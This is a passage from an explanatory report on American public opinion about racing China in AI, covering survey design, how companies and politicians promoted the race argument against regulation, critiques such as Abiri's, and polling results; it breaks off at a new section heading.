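# Public opinion on racing China in AI, and how the race argument affects support for regulation

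## The race argument and how surveys test it

The US debate over regulating artificial intelligence (AI) is largely about China. Companies and politicians have argued against strict rules on AI because they say a less scrupulous rival would move faster and take the lead. Since at least 2024, pollsters have put versions of this argument to the public to learn whether people accept that AI should go largely unregulated so that their own country stays ahead, and whether hearing the argument changes their views on regulation.

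The polls seem at first to contradict each other. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report on a 2025 survey that the pollster Gallup ran with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American technological strength. In it, 79% of US adults called it important for their country to have more advanced AI than others. In the same survey 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI then develops more slowly. People who favour racing can cite the 79%, and people who favour regulation can cite the 80%. Yet if every respondent answered both questions, at least 59% must have given both answers (79 plus 80, minus 100). Most Americans, then, want to lead and want rules. Neither figure shows what they would give up if they could not have both. (Gallup has since published a newer round, *SCSP American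 Priorities for AI* (2026), so these are figures for 2025.)

### Four premises and a conclusion

The race argument is the claim that AI should be developed fast and with few rules because a rival country, usually China, would otherwise lead. Laid out in full, it has four premises:

1. Countries are in a contest over AI, and the leader gains a large advantage.
2. Regulation slows development.
3. Slower development at home hands China the lead.
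4. A Chinese lead would be worse than the harms that regulation would prevent.

Therefore regulation should be light.

Speakers seldom state all four premises. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan opens with premise 1, that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance" (quoted in RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*). Senator Ted Cruz came close to premises 2 and 3 when he said, in announcing a 2025 Senate hearing, that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Speakers mostly leave premise 4 unstated, although the conclusion does not follow without it.

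In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) quotes Cruz and argues that deregulation makes sense only if a lead won by speed lasts, rules slow development enough to matter, and reaching the frontier first adds more security than lightly governed AI takes away. He disputes all three assumptions. His best evidence concerns how long a lead lasts. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of rival AI models, the top American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3% in January 2024 and by 1.7% in February 2025. However, the narrow gap can support either side. A lead of a few months is little reason to give up safety rules, but a delay of a few months could also erase it. Abiri's case that good rules barely slow development is weaker because, as he notes, much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental law.

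Some critics reject the premise that the US and China are racing. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the view that the US–China race began as a fiction and largely still is one, because the race to build human-level AI is mainly between American companies.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, take premise 1 very seriously but reject the conclusion. They accept that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches the most competent humans at most cognitive tasks) might be able to dominate the world, but they oppose racing for three reasons. The United States might lose, the race might start a war because neither side could count the other's AI as easily as it counts missiles, and whichever side hurried might lose control of what it built. They argue that the size of the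 prize makes matters worse because it tempts everyone to skimp on safety. They add that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, so an American push to get there first could provoke a race.

An ordinary voter can resist the argument in less dramatic ways. She may believe in the race but reject premise 2, because she thinks a safety test takes a few weeks and would not change who leads. She may reject premise 4, because she dislikes a Chinese lead but dislikes unsafe AI more. Or she may accept all four premises and ask for mutual limits that bind both the United States and China, so that slowing down at home would no longer give either country the lead. Abiri reports that American officials expect authoritarian competitors to ignore such limits. Whether she can take this last position therefore depends on how much she trusts China to comply.

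### What pollsters ask

A leadership question measures how important people think it is that their country leads in AI, without mentioning any tradeoff. An invented example is "How important is it to you that the United States stays ahead of other countries in AI?" Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans a question of this kind in June 2026. People can answer "very important" without committing to anything. The question is relevant to premise 1 at most, and even then it measures a wish to be first more than a belief about what the leader would gain.

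A trade-off question makes people choose between safety rules and something the rules might sacrifice, such as speed or a lead over China. A pollster could ask, "Should the government require safety tests for powerful AI even if China moves ahead, or drop the tests so that the United States keeps its lead?" This tests premise 4, but the wording assumes premises 2 and 3. The choice of sacrifice matters a good deal, because a person who would accept delay may not accept a Chinese lead. Gallup mentioned slower development in its question about safety rules but left out China. The polling firm Change Research named China in an April 2026 survey, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*.

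Wording can also tilt the choice. America's New Majority Project (2024), a conservative polling project, told respondents that slowing American AI could make "China and the Chinese Communist Party" the world leader in the technology. It then asked whether that outcome or rapid development at home was the greater risk to Americans' safety. Respondents who doubted premise 3 could express that doubt only by answering "don't know". A 2024 poll for the AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that advocates more caution in AI development, tilted the choice toward caution. TIME reported that respondents chose between "a careful controlled approach" that would keep dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, and going as fast as possible to get extremely powerful AI first. Because the cautious option included a national security benefit, respondents could pick it without feeling that they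 had conceded anything to China.

Neither kind of question shows whether the argument persuades people. To test that, researchers use a framing experiment, a survey that randomly assigns the message each person sees. Suppose half the sample reads, "China is investing heavily in AI and could soon overtake the United States," and the other half reads nothing. Everyone then answers, "Do you support a law requiring safety tests for powerful AI?" Because the groups were formed at random, researchers can attribute a difference in their answers to the message if the difference is too large to be due to chance. The message in this example uses a race frame, a way of presenting AI policy that puts competition between countries first. *Effect of Contextual Information on Survey Response* (2023) cites repeated findings that people shift their opinions in the direction of the frame they have just seen.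 Some shift is therefore expected, and the important questions are how large it is and whether it survives an opposing message.

A conjoint experiment also randomizes what respondents see, but it varies the policies themselves. A respondent might choose between a package with mandatory tests and a one-year delay and another with voluntary tests and no delay. Researchers combine the features at random across many such pairs, so they can estimate how much each feature raises or lowers support.

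A before-and-after test asks people the same question twice, with an argument in between. For example, a pollster might ask "Do you support mandatory safety tests?", show a paragraph claiming that the tests would let China win, and then repeat the question. Because the test compares each person's two answers, it can detect small changes in opinion with a fairly small sample. However, it has no control group that doesn't see the argument. Some people will change their answer because they have had longer to think or have guessed what the pollster is looking for, while others will repeat their first answer to look consistent.

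A public consultation survey comes closest to a debate, because it briefs people on a proposal and shows them arguments for and against it before asking for a decision. A hypothetical question might read: "A bill would require companies to test powerful AI before release. Supporters say the tests would prevent disasters. Opponents say they would slow American companies while China catches up. Would you recommend that Congress pass it?" The result estimates what people conclude after hearing both sides. Few voters ever get such a briefing, so the result poorly predicts what the same people would say in an ordinary poll. It also depends on the survey's writers presenting both sides equally well.

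### What counts as "support for regulation"

Headlines use the same phrase for at least four things: a slower pace of development, safety testing before release, state laws on AI, and a halt. People can support one and oppose another. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, asked separately about slow, heavily regulated development and about an immediate pause until developers prove AI is safe. The pause drew somewhat less support.

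Support for a policy also depends on the alternative the survey offers. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a majority would ban data centres from their area when the alternative was data centres with no AI rules, but not when the alternative was data centres with guardrails. People who chose the ban in the first case may only have been rejecting the lack of rules.

State laws cause the most confusion. Some politicians and companies want pre-emption, a federal law or order that stops US states from making their own AI rules. TechNet, a network of technology executives, announced a poll in which a bipartisan majority preferred a single national AI policy. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025), from an advocacy group for children and families, reported strong opposition to a ten-year ban on state AI laws. These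 results can both be right, because a voter may want Congress to write one national law and still object to blocking state laws before Congress has written anything. Support for a single policy also doesn't show how strict a policy the voter wants.

The race argument is stronger against some of these policies than others. A halt would cause the longest delay, so premises 2 and 3 are most plausible there. The argument is much weaker against a test that lasts a few weeks. Even if an experiment found that a race message reduced support for a pause, the same message might not reduce support for testing.

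### Samples, sponsors and margins of error

A probability sample is drawn at random from nearly the whole population. An opt-in sample consists of people who volunteered for an online panel, often after seeing an advertisement and usually for a small reward. In 2021 Pew gave the same questionnaire to three panels of each kind, nearly 30,000 adults in all. Pew reported its finding in the study's title, *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels*.

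Some poll respondents do not answer in earnest. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, checked 11,114 opt-in respondents for bogus answers, and 18% failed at least one check. One in ten claimed to have visited the International Space Station. Such people tend to answer yes to any question, so they can inflate agreement with "America must win the AI race" as easily as with "AI needs an off switch". Panels that pollsters recruit offline at random generally avoid this problem. A newer problem is AI agents posing as people. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tested for them on seven platforms. Between 6% and 41% of respondents failed, compared with 2.4% of people surveyed in person.

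Opt-in experiments are still useful because random assignment keeps the two groups comparable even when the volunteers are unrepresentative. It is harder to say how well their results apply to the whole country. Respondents who skip the message make its measured effect smaller, but *Opt-in Online Research* (Langer, 2026) quotes a finding by Pape and Price that question wording has more effect in opt-in panels than in probability panels. An opt-in experiment could therefore understate or overstate the message's effect on the public.

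Whoever pays for a poll usually has a say in its questions and headline. A Brookings article on interest groups observes that polls are powerful in lobbying largely because they look like neutral evidence. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from ITIF, a think tank that favours light regulation of technology, attacks an AI poll by the Democratic-aligned firm Blue Rose Research on these grounds. Blue Rose had asked people to choose between helping workers at the expense of technology companies' profits and helping the companies at the expense of jobs, which ITIF calls a false choice. The same complaint would apply to a trade-off question about China if safety rules would in fact barely slow AI development. But a pollster who mentions no downside learns nothing about priorities, so the better test is whether the trade-off is realistic and the wording fair to both options. A result that conflicts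 with the sponsor's interests also deserves somewhat more trust.

The margin of error measures only how far a random sample is likely to differ from the population by chance. For a share $p$ among $n$ people drawn at random, it is about $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$ at the usual 95% confidence level. If pollsters repeated the survey 100 times, about 95 of the results would fall within that distance of the true figure. With 1,000 respondents and an even split, the margin is ±3.1 points. Pollsters then weight their data, counting some answers more heavily so that the sample resembles the population. This widens the margin, to ±3.8 points in an example from Langer Research Associates' *MoE Machine*. The margin does not include errors from slanted wording or insincere answers, as Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* warns. Opt-in samples are not drawn at random, and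 the American Association for Public Opinion Research, in a passage that Langer quotes, calls it "misleading" to report a margin of sampling error for them. The AI Policy Institute still reported ±4.2 points for its 1,007 online volunteers.

Surveys estimate differences between groups much less precisely than single percentages. In a framing experiment with 1,000 people, 500 of whom read a race message, the margin of error on the difference between the two halves is $1.96\sqrt{0.25/500+0.25/500}$, or about ±6 points. If 70% of those who read nothing support safety tests and 66% of those who read the message do, the drop is four points, but the data are compatible with anything from a ten-point drop to a two-point rise. The researchers would report no significant effect, but that would not show that the message has no effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true three-point drop from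 50% support, they would need roughly 4,400 people in each group. With 20,000 people in each group, even a one-point shift is statistically significant, though it may matter only in a very close vote.

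## How companies and politicians have promoted the race argument

Supporters of the race argument made it to officials for years before pollsters began asking voters about it. Some used it to ask for military contracts or limits on China's access to advanced chips, and others used it to ask for fewer rules at home.

### The case in its supporters' terms

Supporters of the race argument begin with what the winner would gain. In *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), its main statement of AI policy, the Trump administration says that the country with the largest AI industry will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. In Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025) of a Senate hearing that May, Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, predicts that the leader in AI will shape the global order of this century.

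Proponents of the race argument also say that a Chinese lead would be worse than an American one. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, believes that Chinese leaders see AI as a way to control their population. He warned that China would offer the same surveillance tools to other governments, many of which already use Chinese 5G equipment (Mollman, 2023, *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. ‘go very differently’*). Cruz, in *Will AI’s Future be American?*, argued that America must win so that AI carries Western rather than authoritarian values.

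The most persuasive part of the race argument is that American rules would constrain American companies more than Chinese ones. OpenAI (2025), the maker of ChatGPT, told the White House that states can enforce AI laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones, and that Chinese developers therefore benefit when states pass them. David Sacks, an investor who served as President Trump's "AI czar" and still advises the White House, made the same point in July 2026, writing that "the rest of the world won't play by our rules" (quoted in Axios, *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*, 2026).

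Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make the problem worse. Axios points out that US regulators cannot directly control whether a Chinese company publishes one. If Congress required safety tests that delayed American releases by six months, a Chinese developer could publish an equally capable, untested model in the meantime. Americans would then face much of the danger Congress wanted to prevent, and their companies would have fallen behind. A voter could find this convincing without thinking a Chinese lead worse than an AI accident, as long as she thought American rules could not prevent the accident.

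The scenario works only if Chinese models are about as capable as American ones. If American companies are ahead, the most dangerous abilities will appear first in American models, and American tests could detect them before anyone else has them. The scenario also leaves out rules on how businesses use AI. An American bank would have to follow those rules whichever country's model it used.

Supporters also appeal to history. Cruz told the hearing that Congress chose to regulate the internet lightly in the 1990s, including through a ten-year moratorium on internet taxes, while European countries regulated it heavily. He said the American and European economies were almost the same size in 1993, and that the American one is now more than 50% larger. But he attributed nearly all of that difference to technology and the shale boom together, so his figure does not show how much internet regulation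 mattered, let alone what effect a safety test for AI would have.

### Early uses, 2017–2024

American fears of losing an AI race date from 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, describes how American companies used those fears. Citing the New Yorker, it reports that in 2017 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, warned American intelligence officers of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI would need billions of dollars in public money to keep up. An official who looked into the warning came to regard it as a sales pitch.

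Mark Zuckerberg used the race argument against regulation in 2018, when the Senate questioned him about the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He warned that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, it would fall behind Chinese competitors. His prepared notes, which Abiri cites, also included the claim that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. The senators were concerned about privacy and market power. Companies were using the argument several years before anyone proposed safety tests for large AI models.

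Others used the same premise to argue for nearly the opposite policy. In 2021 a national commission on AI, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned about China's progress and recommended a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration imposed broad export controls in October 2022. After the release of ChatGPT, according to Transformer, key officials came to believe that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. They responded by restricting what American chip companies could sell. President Biden also issued an executive order on AI safety, and in his farewell address he called for safeguards while insisting that America, not China, must lead.

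Andreessen used the race argument to call for deregulation in a 2023 essay. He considered five risks of AI, dismissed four, and accepted only that bad people would use AI to do bad things, which he thought existing laws and defensive uses of AI could handle. He then named Chinese dominance as "the single greatest risk of AI". He wanted companies large and small to build as fast as they could, without government protection from competitors, and he wanted no regulatory barriers to open-source AI. His support for open-source AI is hard to reconcile with his warning about China, because Chinese developers can download open American models too. The White House later partly answered this objection by arguing that open American models could become the global standard and so have strategic value.

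That July, Andreessen told the podcaster Joe Rogan that mentioning China changed how officials in Washington talked about AI. He said the same official who disliked the technology companies and wanted to damage them would want them to succeed once he brought up China. Andreessen has an interest in saying that his pitch works, but Samm Sacks of the think tank New America, who is critical of the race argument, described a similar effect. She told Transformer it was an open secret that people in Washington can get almost anything done by attaching the word China to it. These accounts are not evidence about voters, who hear the argument less often and don't oversee the industry.

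### The government takes up the argument in 2025

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day. Sacks cited R1 as proof that Trump was right, saying Biden's order had hampered American companies "without asking whether China would do the same".

The next day Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post. "Dear President Trump, America must win the AI war," it read, according to Albergotti (2025), in *Scale AI CEO to Trump*. The advertisement linked to a letter with five recommendations. Four concerned government spending, the workforce, federal data and energy. In the fifth, Wang called for tests of the most advanced models and federal standards for evaluating them, although he wanted a framework that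 would not stifle innovation. He told Albergotti, "Safety is not the number one goal. Leadership is the number one goal."

In March the White House collected proposals for its AI Action Plan. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and listed four strategic advantages for China: its ability to marshal resources quickly, its infrastructure lending abroad, American state laws on AI, and American legal limits on using copyrighted work to train models. OpenAI counted 781 AI bills in the states that year. It proposed that companies voluntarily share information with the federal government and let it test their models. In return they would get protection from liability, including pre-emption of state rules on the security of the most advanced models. As an example, OpenAI cited SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required safety testing.

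OpenAI's submission supports premise 3 with an argument about enforcement, but gives no estimate of how much any state law would slow the company down. According to Transformer, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every policy proposal, even the one on copyright. Google also asked for pre-emption. Its submission, which Abiri quotes, described a "global AI competition" that policy decisions would settle. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, also endorsed American dominance, but it asked the government to build the capacity to assess any powerful AI system quickly.

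Cruz held his hearing, "Winning the AI Race", on May 8. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025) said the hearing would examine how removing regulatory barriers could secure American dominance. Altman testified that requiring developers to have their systems vetted before release would be "disastrous". Asked about federal standards, he said they could help but he didn't think the industry needed them, and he later called for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". Two years earlier, before the Senate, he had openly embraced calls for regulation.

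The other speakers agreed much more about the race than about rules. Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, called AI a race that the United States could lose, and her opening statement asked for more computing capacity, open ecosystems, domestic manufacturing, talent and wider sales abroad. Brad Smith of Microsoft thought the winner would be the country whose technology the rest of the world adopted most broadly. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, also wanted to "win against China", and her proposals for doing so included a bill on federal AI standards. Cruz treated such standards as paternalism. He told Fox News Digital afterwards that losing would have "catastrophic" consequences, as reported in Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*. Two weeks after the hearing, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws.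 Its proponents said it was necessary to beat China, but it did not become law.

In July the administration published the AI Action Plan, signed by Sacks and two others. Under the heading "Remove Red Tape and Onerous Regulation", the plan tells agencies to find and repeal federal rules that unnecessarily hinder AI. It also tells agencies that fund AI projects to consider each state's "AI regulatory climate" and to limit funding if the state's rules might make that funding less effective. These proposals are milder than the plan's language about global dominance might suggest. The plan says states may pass "prudent laws" that do not unduly restrict innovation, and it calls for the federal government to evaluate national security risks in the most advanced models and to invest in biosecurity.

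In December, Trump went further with an order against state AI laws. Sacks championed it after months of lobbying by OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz, according to Insurance Journal (2025). The companies warned that state laws could overwhelm a young industry and harm American competitiveness with China. In an interview about the order, Sacks stressed a different problem, the cost to startups of complying with fifty sets of rules. That problem would exist even if China had no AI industry, and a single federal law would solve it, even a strict one.

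### Kimi K3 and the call for a slowdown

Sacks made the race argument again in 2026, after he had given up the title of AI czar. In Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, he describes a "moral panic" about AI and fears that Americans will overreact and hand the technology to China. Soon afterwards, on July 16, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding (programming what users see on a website) and cost roughly 40% less. Sacks wrote that America was "tying itself in knots" with bans on new data centres and a push for federal agencies to approve models before release, and that this was how to lose the race.

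Kimi K3 is good evidence that the American lead is small, but it offers little evidence that regulation is the reason. Federal approval of new models was still only a proposal when Moonshot caught up, so it cannot have held the American companies back. Sacks could reply that requiring approval would shrink the lead further. He may be right, but that depends on how long approval would take, which Kimi K3's test scores don't measure.

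About five weeks earlier, Anthropic had drawn a different conclusion, proposing that the government be able to block the release of advanced models that fail independent safety tests, with penalties tied to a company's global revenue. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, takes the Chinese threat as seriously as Sacks does. He has warned that China could surpass the United States economically and militarily if it built powerful AI first, and he has called for tighter export controls. Sacks regards proposals like Anthropic's as "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies want rules that would burden their competitors.

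In September 2026, Amodei, Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, backed a coordinated slowdown in AI development. Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins".

Whether the call for a slowdown contradicts the executives' earlier warnings about China depends on who would take part. In 2023 Amodei told Congress, in testimony that Abiri quotes, that an American pause would only hand power to adversaries with different values. That objection still applies if only American companies slow down, but it is much weaker if Chinese developers do too, because premise 3 assumes that only one side slows down. Trump's answer restates premise 1, which supporters of mutual limits can accept.

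Cooperation with China had already caused a political fight that year. Senator Bernie Sanders called for it at a Capitol Hill panel with two Chinese scientists, and conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country other than the United States set the global standard. Yet within days the Wall Street Journal reported that the two governments were considering official talks on AI, with Bessent leading the American side.

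### Campaigns aimed at voters

Companies have also taken the argument to the public. In 2024 Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that claimed SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI" and urged Californians to contact their legislators about the bill. In 2025 the American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, ran Facebook and television advertisements about an AI race with China. Its chief executive, Doug Kelly, argued that a patchwork of state laws would slow American innovation and let China surge ahead.

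The largest of these efforts is Leading the Future, a super PAC that Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI launched in August 2025. It raised more than $100 million, according to Transformer. Its stated mission is to support candidates "aligned with the pro-AI agenda" and to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". It has an offshoot called Build American AI.

The super PAC's mission makes the race argument part of its test for candidates. Voters may still hear little about China from the group, because it can support a candidate with advertisements about jobs, children or something unrelated to AI. A win for such a candidate would not show that the race argument had persuaded anyone unless the advertisements had made that argument.

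### Who profits from the argument

Many of the people who promote the race argument stand to gain if officials accept it. Scale AI labels and generates data for training AI, and Wang's letter urged the government to spend more of its AI budget on data. The company had won a $249 million defence contract in 2022. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and energy to beat China in a widely read 2024 essay. He then launched a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres and now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion.

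Some critics also see opportunism in the timing of the argument. Lee (2025) wrote in *Big Tech Always Gets Its Way With This White House* that China is a "useful bogeyman" until large technology companies want to sell to it. The chipmaker Nvidia, for example, calls export controls misguided and believes that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Sacks would rather have Chinese AI run on American chips than have China learn to make its own, and he insists in Bloomberg's *Trump’s AI Czar David Sacks Rebuffs Criticism of China Stance* (2025) that he is a "China hawk". His position is at least coherent, since selling chips to China could help America win if winning means that everyone depends on American technology.

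The speakers' financial interests don't settle whether the race argument is true. A chip company would lobby against export controls whether or not they worked, and Wang would want a larger data budget whether or not China was catching up. Albergotti similarly calls it a "huge mistake" to dismiss Wang's proposals as self-interested hype. Financial interests do explain why the public hears the argument so often, and they are a reason to check the speakers' figures. Critics of the argument also have backers. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks. Under its earlier name, Open Philanthropy, the foundation gave OpenAI $30 million and funded two of the research groups that helped shape Biden's policy of containing China.

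### Abiri's case against deregulating to win

Abiri spends most of his paper on whether deregulation would deliver the security its supporters promise, rather than on their motives. He calls their doctrine the "Regulation Sacrifice": the belief that every month gained is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk from oversight, so a country should win first and fix problems later. He tests the doctrine's assumptions one at a time.

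Supporters expect a lead to last because rivals will struggle to pay for data centres that cost billions, export controls will deny them the best chips, and customers who have built AI into their business will not want to switch. Abiri answers that the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank even though the United States had about ten times China's computing capacity and, in 2024, attracted nearly twelve times as much private investment in AI. He attributes this partly to falling costs. The price of running a model fell 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, and DeepSeek reported spending only about $6 million to train a model that performed like one of OpenAI's, although its full development costs were probably much higher. Knowledge also spreads through published models, security breaches and people who change jobs. In 2022, 47% of top AI researchers had taken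 their first degree in China.

This is strong evidence against a lead of many years. It is a weaker answer to people who expect AGI to arrive suddenly, because they think a lead of a few months could be decisive at the right moment. Abiri accepts that a short lead might justify the sacrifice if it brought decisive benefits, but he doubts that it would. He describes the tradeoff as accepting permanent risks in exchange for temporary benefits.

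He also disputes that rules slow companies down much. He argues that clear rules can even speed up development, because companies invest more readily when they know what the law requires. Altman's testimony to the senators suggests the opposite, but he predicted disaster without giving any measurements. Neither man shows how many weeks or months a particular safety test would add to development.

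Abiri focuses mainly on whether racing makes a country safer. In the near term, he argues, a country without rules is more exposed to cyberattacks and AI-generated disinformation because it has dropped requirements such as labels showing where content came from. In the medium term, advanced models could guide small groups through making biological weapons, and deregulation would remove safeguards such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. In the long term, countries racing towards AGI would be tempted to deploy systems they could not control. If each country drops its safeguards because it fears the other will, both end up less safe, which explains his title, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*.

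Abiri's evidence that leads are short somewhat weakens this part of his case. If capabilities spread within months, then dangerous ones will also spread from countries with weaker rules, and American tests of American models will protect Americans only briefly. This is a form of Sacks's argument, but it applies to some of the safeguards on Abiri's list more than others. A company that screens DNA orders can stop a dangerous order whichever model the customer used to design it, while testing a model before release gives less protection if a similar foreign model is already available for download. Abiri's reasoning therefore supports some kinds of domestic regulation much better than others, and for the most advanced models it is a reason to want mutual limits.

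### What China wants from AI

Other critics think Americans have misunderstood China. Transformer reports that China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive national plan for AI, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The plan is about spreading AI through industry, and its most urgent aims are to boost the economy and cope with demographic change. The five-year plan that China released in March 2026 mentions general AI only to say that the country will "explore development paths" for it. The government also has not gathered the country's computing power in one place, as a serious state project to build AGI would require.

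The heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and the AI developer Zhipu have said that they want to build AGI, but they have far less money for it than their American rivals. Zhipu had raised around $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. DeepSeek and Moonshot both came close to the best American models with fewer resources, however, so low spending does not show that Chinese companies cannot compete.

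Abiri reads Chinese policy differently. He quotes Xi Jinping telling the Politburo in 2018 that China must occupy "the high ground" in critical AI technologies, and a prominent Chinese computer scientist who called AI a "strategic commanding height" in the competition between major powers. He also sees competitive pressure in Chinese regulation. When China completed its rules for generative AI in July 2023, it dropped a draft requirement for blanket licensing before release but kept security assessments, algorithm registration and strict content controls. Chinese developers therefore work under rules, some heavier than anything in American federal law, though many protect the Communist Party more than the public. Abiri concedes that outsiders have to infer Beijing's intentions from speeches and successive drafts, because the government deliberates in secret.

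Much of the disagreement comes from people using the word "race" to mean different things. Transformer's evidence is strong against the belief, common in Biden's White House, that the Chinese state is rushing to build AGI. It is much weaker against the view of Sacks, who would consider the race won if "the world runs on the American technology stack". Sriram Krishnan, another of Trump's AI advisers, even calls the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. If China wants AI in every factory and sells cheap models abroad, it is competing in the contest Sacks describes. But price and availability matter a great deal in that contest, and it is harder to argue that a few weeks of safety testing would decide the outcome.

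American talk of a race may also affect what China does. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said this line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

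## The case that the public backs the race

Most Americans share the aim that Cruz and Sacks argue for. In spring 2025, RAND, a nonprofit research institute, asked roughly 2,000 adults how important it was for the United States to lead the world in AI, on a scale from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest). Of those surveyed, 72% answered 6 or higher, and 37% answered 10. When asked how concerned they would be if China became the world leader, 72% again answered 6 or higher, and 38% answered 10. Only about 15% scored American leadership below 5, including 6% who gave it a 0.

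Gallup, with the Special Competitive Studies Project, surveyed 3,128 adults, in April and May 2025 according to *Key takeaways on Americans’ use and knowledge of and trust in AI* (Uchida, 2025). Vigers and Lall report that 85% of Americans agreed that a global competition for the most advanced AI was already under way. This supports the first half of premise 1, that countries are in a contest. It doesn't show that people think the winner gains a large advantage, although the 79% who wanted the US to have more advanced AI than other countries presumably saw some benefit in being ahead.

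Gallup found that Americans' support for developing AI-enabled weapons is conditional on other nations developing them first. This is close to the race argument, since people who answer this way will accept a technology they would otherwise avoid because a rival has it. However, weapons are the easiest case for that reasoning, because an army may need a weapon to counter the same weapon. It is less obvious that a country needs to drop its safety tests because a rival has none.

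Americans also worry about China's progress. In February 2025, a few weeks after DeepSeek released R1, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation told 2,076 registered voters that China's latest models were on par with American ones. In the group's *National Tracking Poll* (2025), 47% said this threatened national security, 30% said it could hurt American businesses and jobs, and 23% were not concerned. The poll probably overstates the worry, because two of the three answers expressed it and nobody could answer "not sure". Verasight's *A majority worry about other nations winning the AI race* reports a lower figure from that summer, when about 60% of 1,509 adults were at least somewhat concerned about foreign nations winning, 30% were not at all concerned, and the rest were unfamiliar with the topic.

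Change Research's *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation* reports that in March 2025, 65% of voters, including majorities in both parties, considered preserving America's AI lead over China a worthwhile goal. Change Research told 2,299 registered voters, recruited through online advertisements and text messages, that the government had policies to slow China's development of AI. They could answer that protecting America's lead is vital and the policies should continue, that the goal makes sense but the policies "aren't working and hurt U.S. companies", that the United States shouldn't try to limit China's AI at all, or that they weren't sure. The 65% apparently combines the first two answers, which would mean that some of the majority supported the goal but thought the government was pursuing it badly.

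Even so, this is good evidence that many voters want the government to act to protect the US lead in AI. But the policies in the question hold China back, as the export controls on chips do, so support for them doesn't show how voters want the government to treat American developers.

### What familiarity with AI changes

RAND also asked respondents to rate their familiarity with AI applications such as ChatGPT, DeepSeek and self-driving cars. Among people of the same sex, age and education, those who felt more familiar with AI rated American leadership as more important, but they were not noticeably more or less worried about a Chinese lead.

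RAND concludes that many Americans want their country to lead in AI because they see opportunities in the technology, but dislike the idea of China leading because of how they see China in general. The second conclusion is plausible. If people who know little about AI worry about a Chinese lead as much as people who know it well, their worry probably has little to do with what AI can do.

The first conclusion is less certain. People who are enthusiastic about technology may try more AI products and also want their country to be good at making them, even if familiarity itself has no effect. People who follow the news closely will have heard more about both ChatGPT and the race. RAND's analysis did not control for enthusiasm about technology, attention to the news or party. Later Gallup polling also makes it doubtful that familiarity increases enthusiasm. The share of adults who call themselves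 very or somewhat knowledgeable about AI rose from 60% in 2025 to 68% in 2026, while optimism about its effects on the economy, productivity and jobs fell.

The two attitudes also affect the race argument differently. Premise 4 depends on how bad people think a Chinese lead would be. If that judgement comes from their view of China, explaining AI to them is unlikely to change it, while a trade deal or a spying scandal might. Someone who mainly wants the opportunities has a weaker reason to race, because she could enjoy many of them even if China were slightly ahead. Many Americans already use Chinese technology. RAND points out that DeepSeek's app topped Apple's and Google's American app stores in January 2025, and that a third of adults use TikTok.

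### Why Pew's figure looks so much lower

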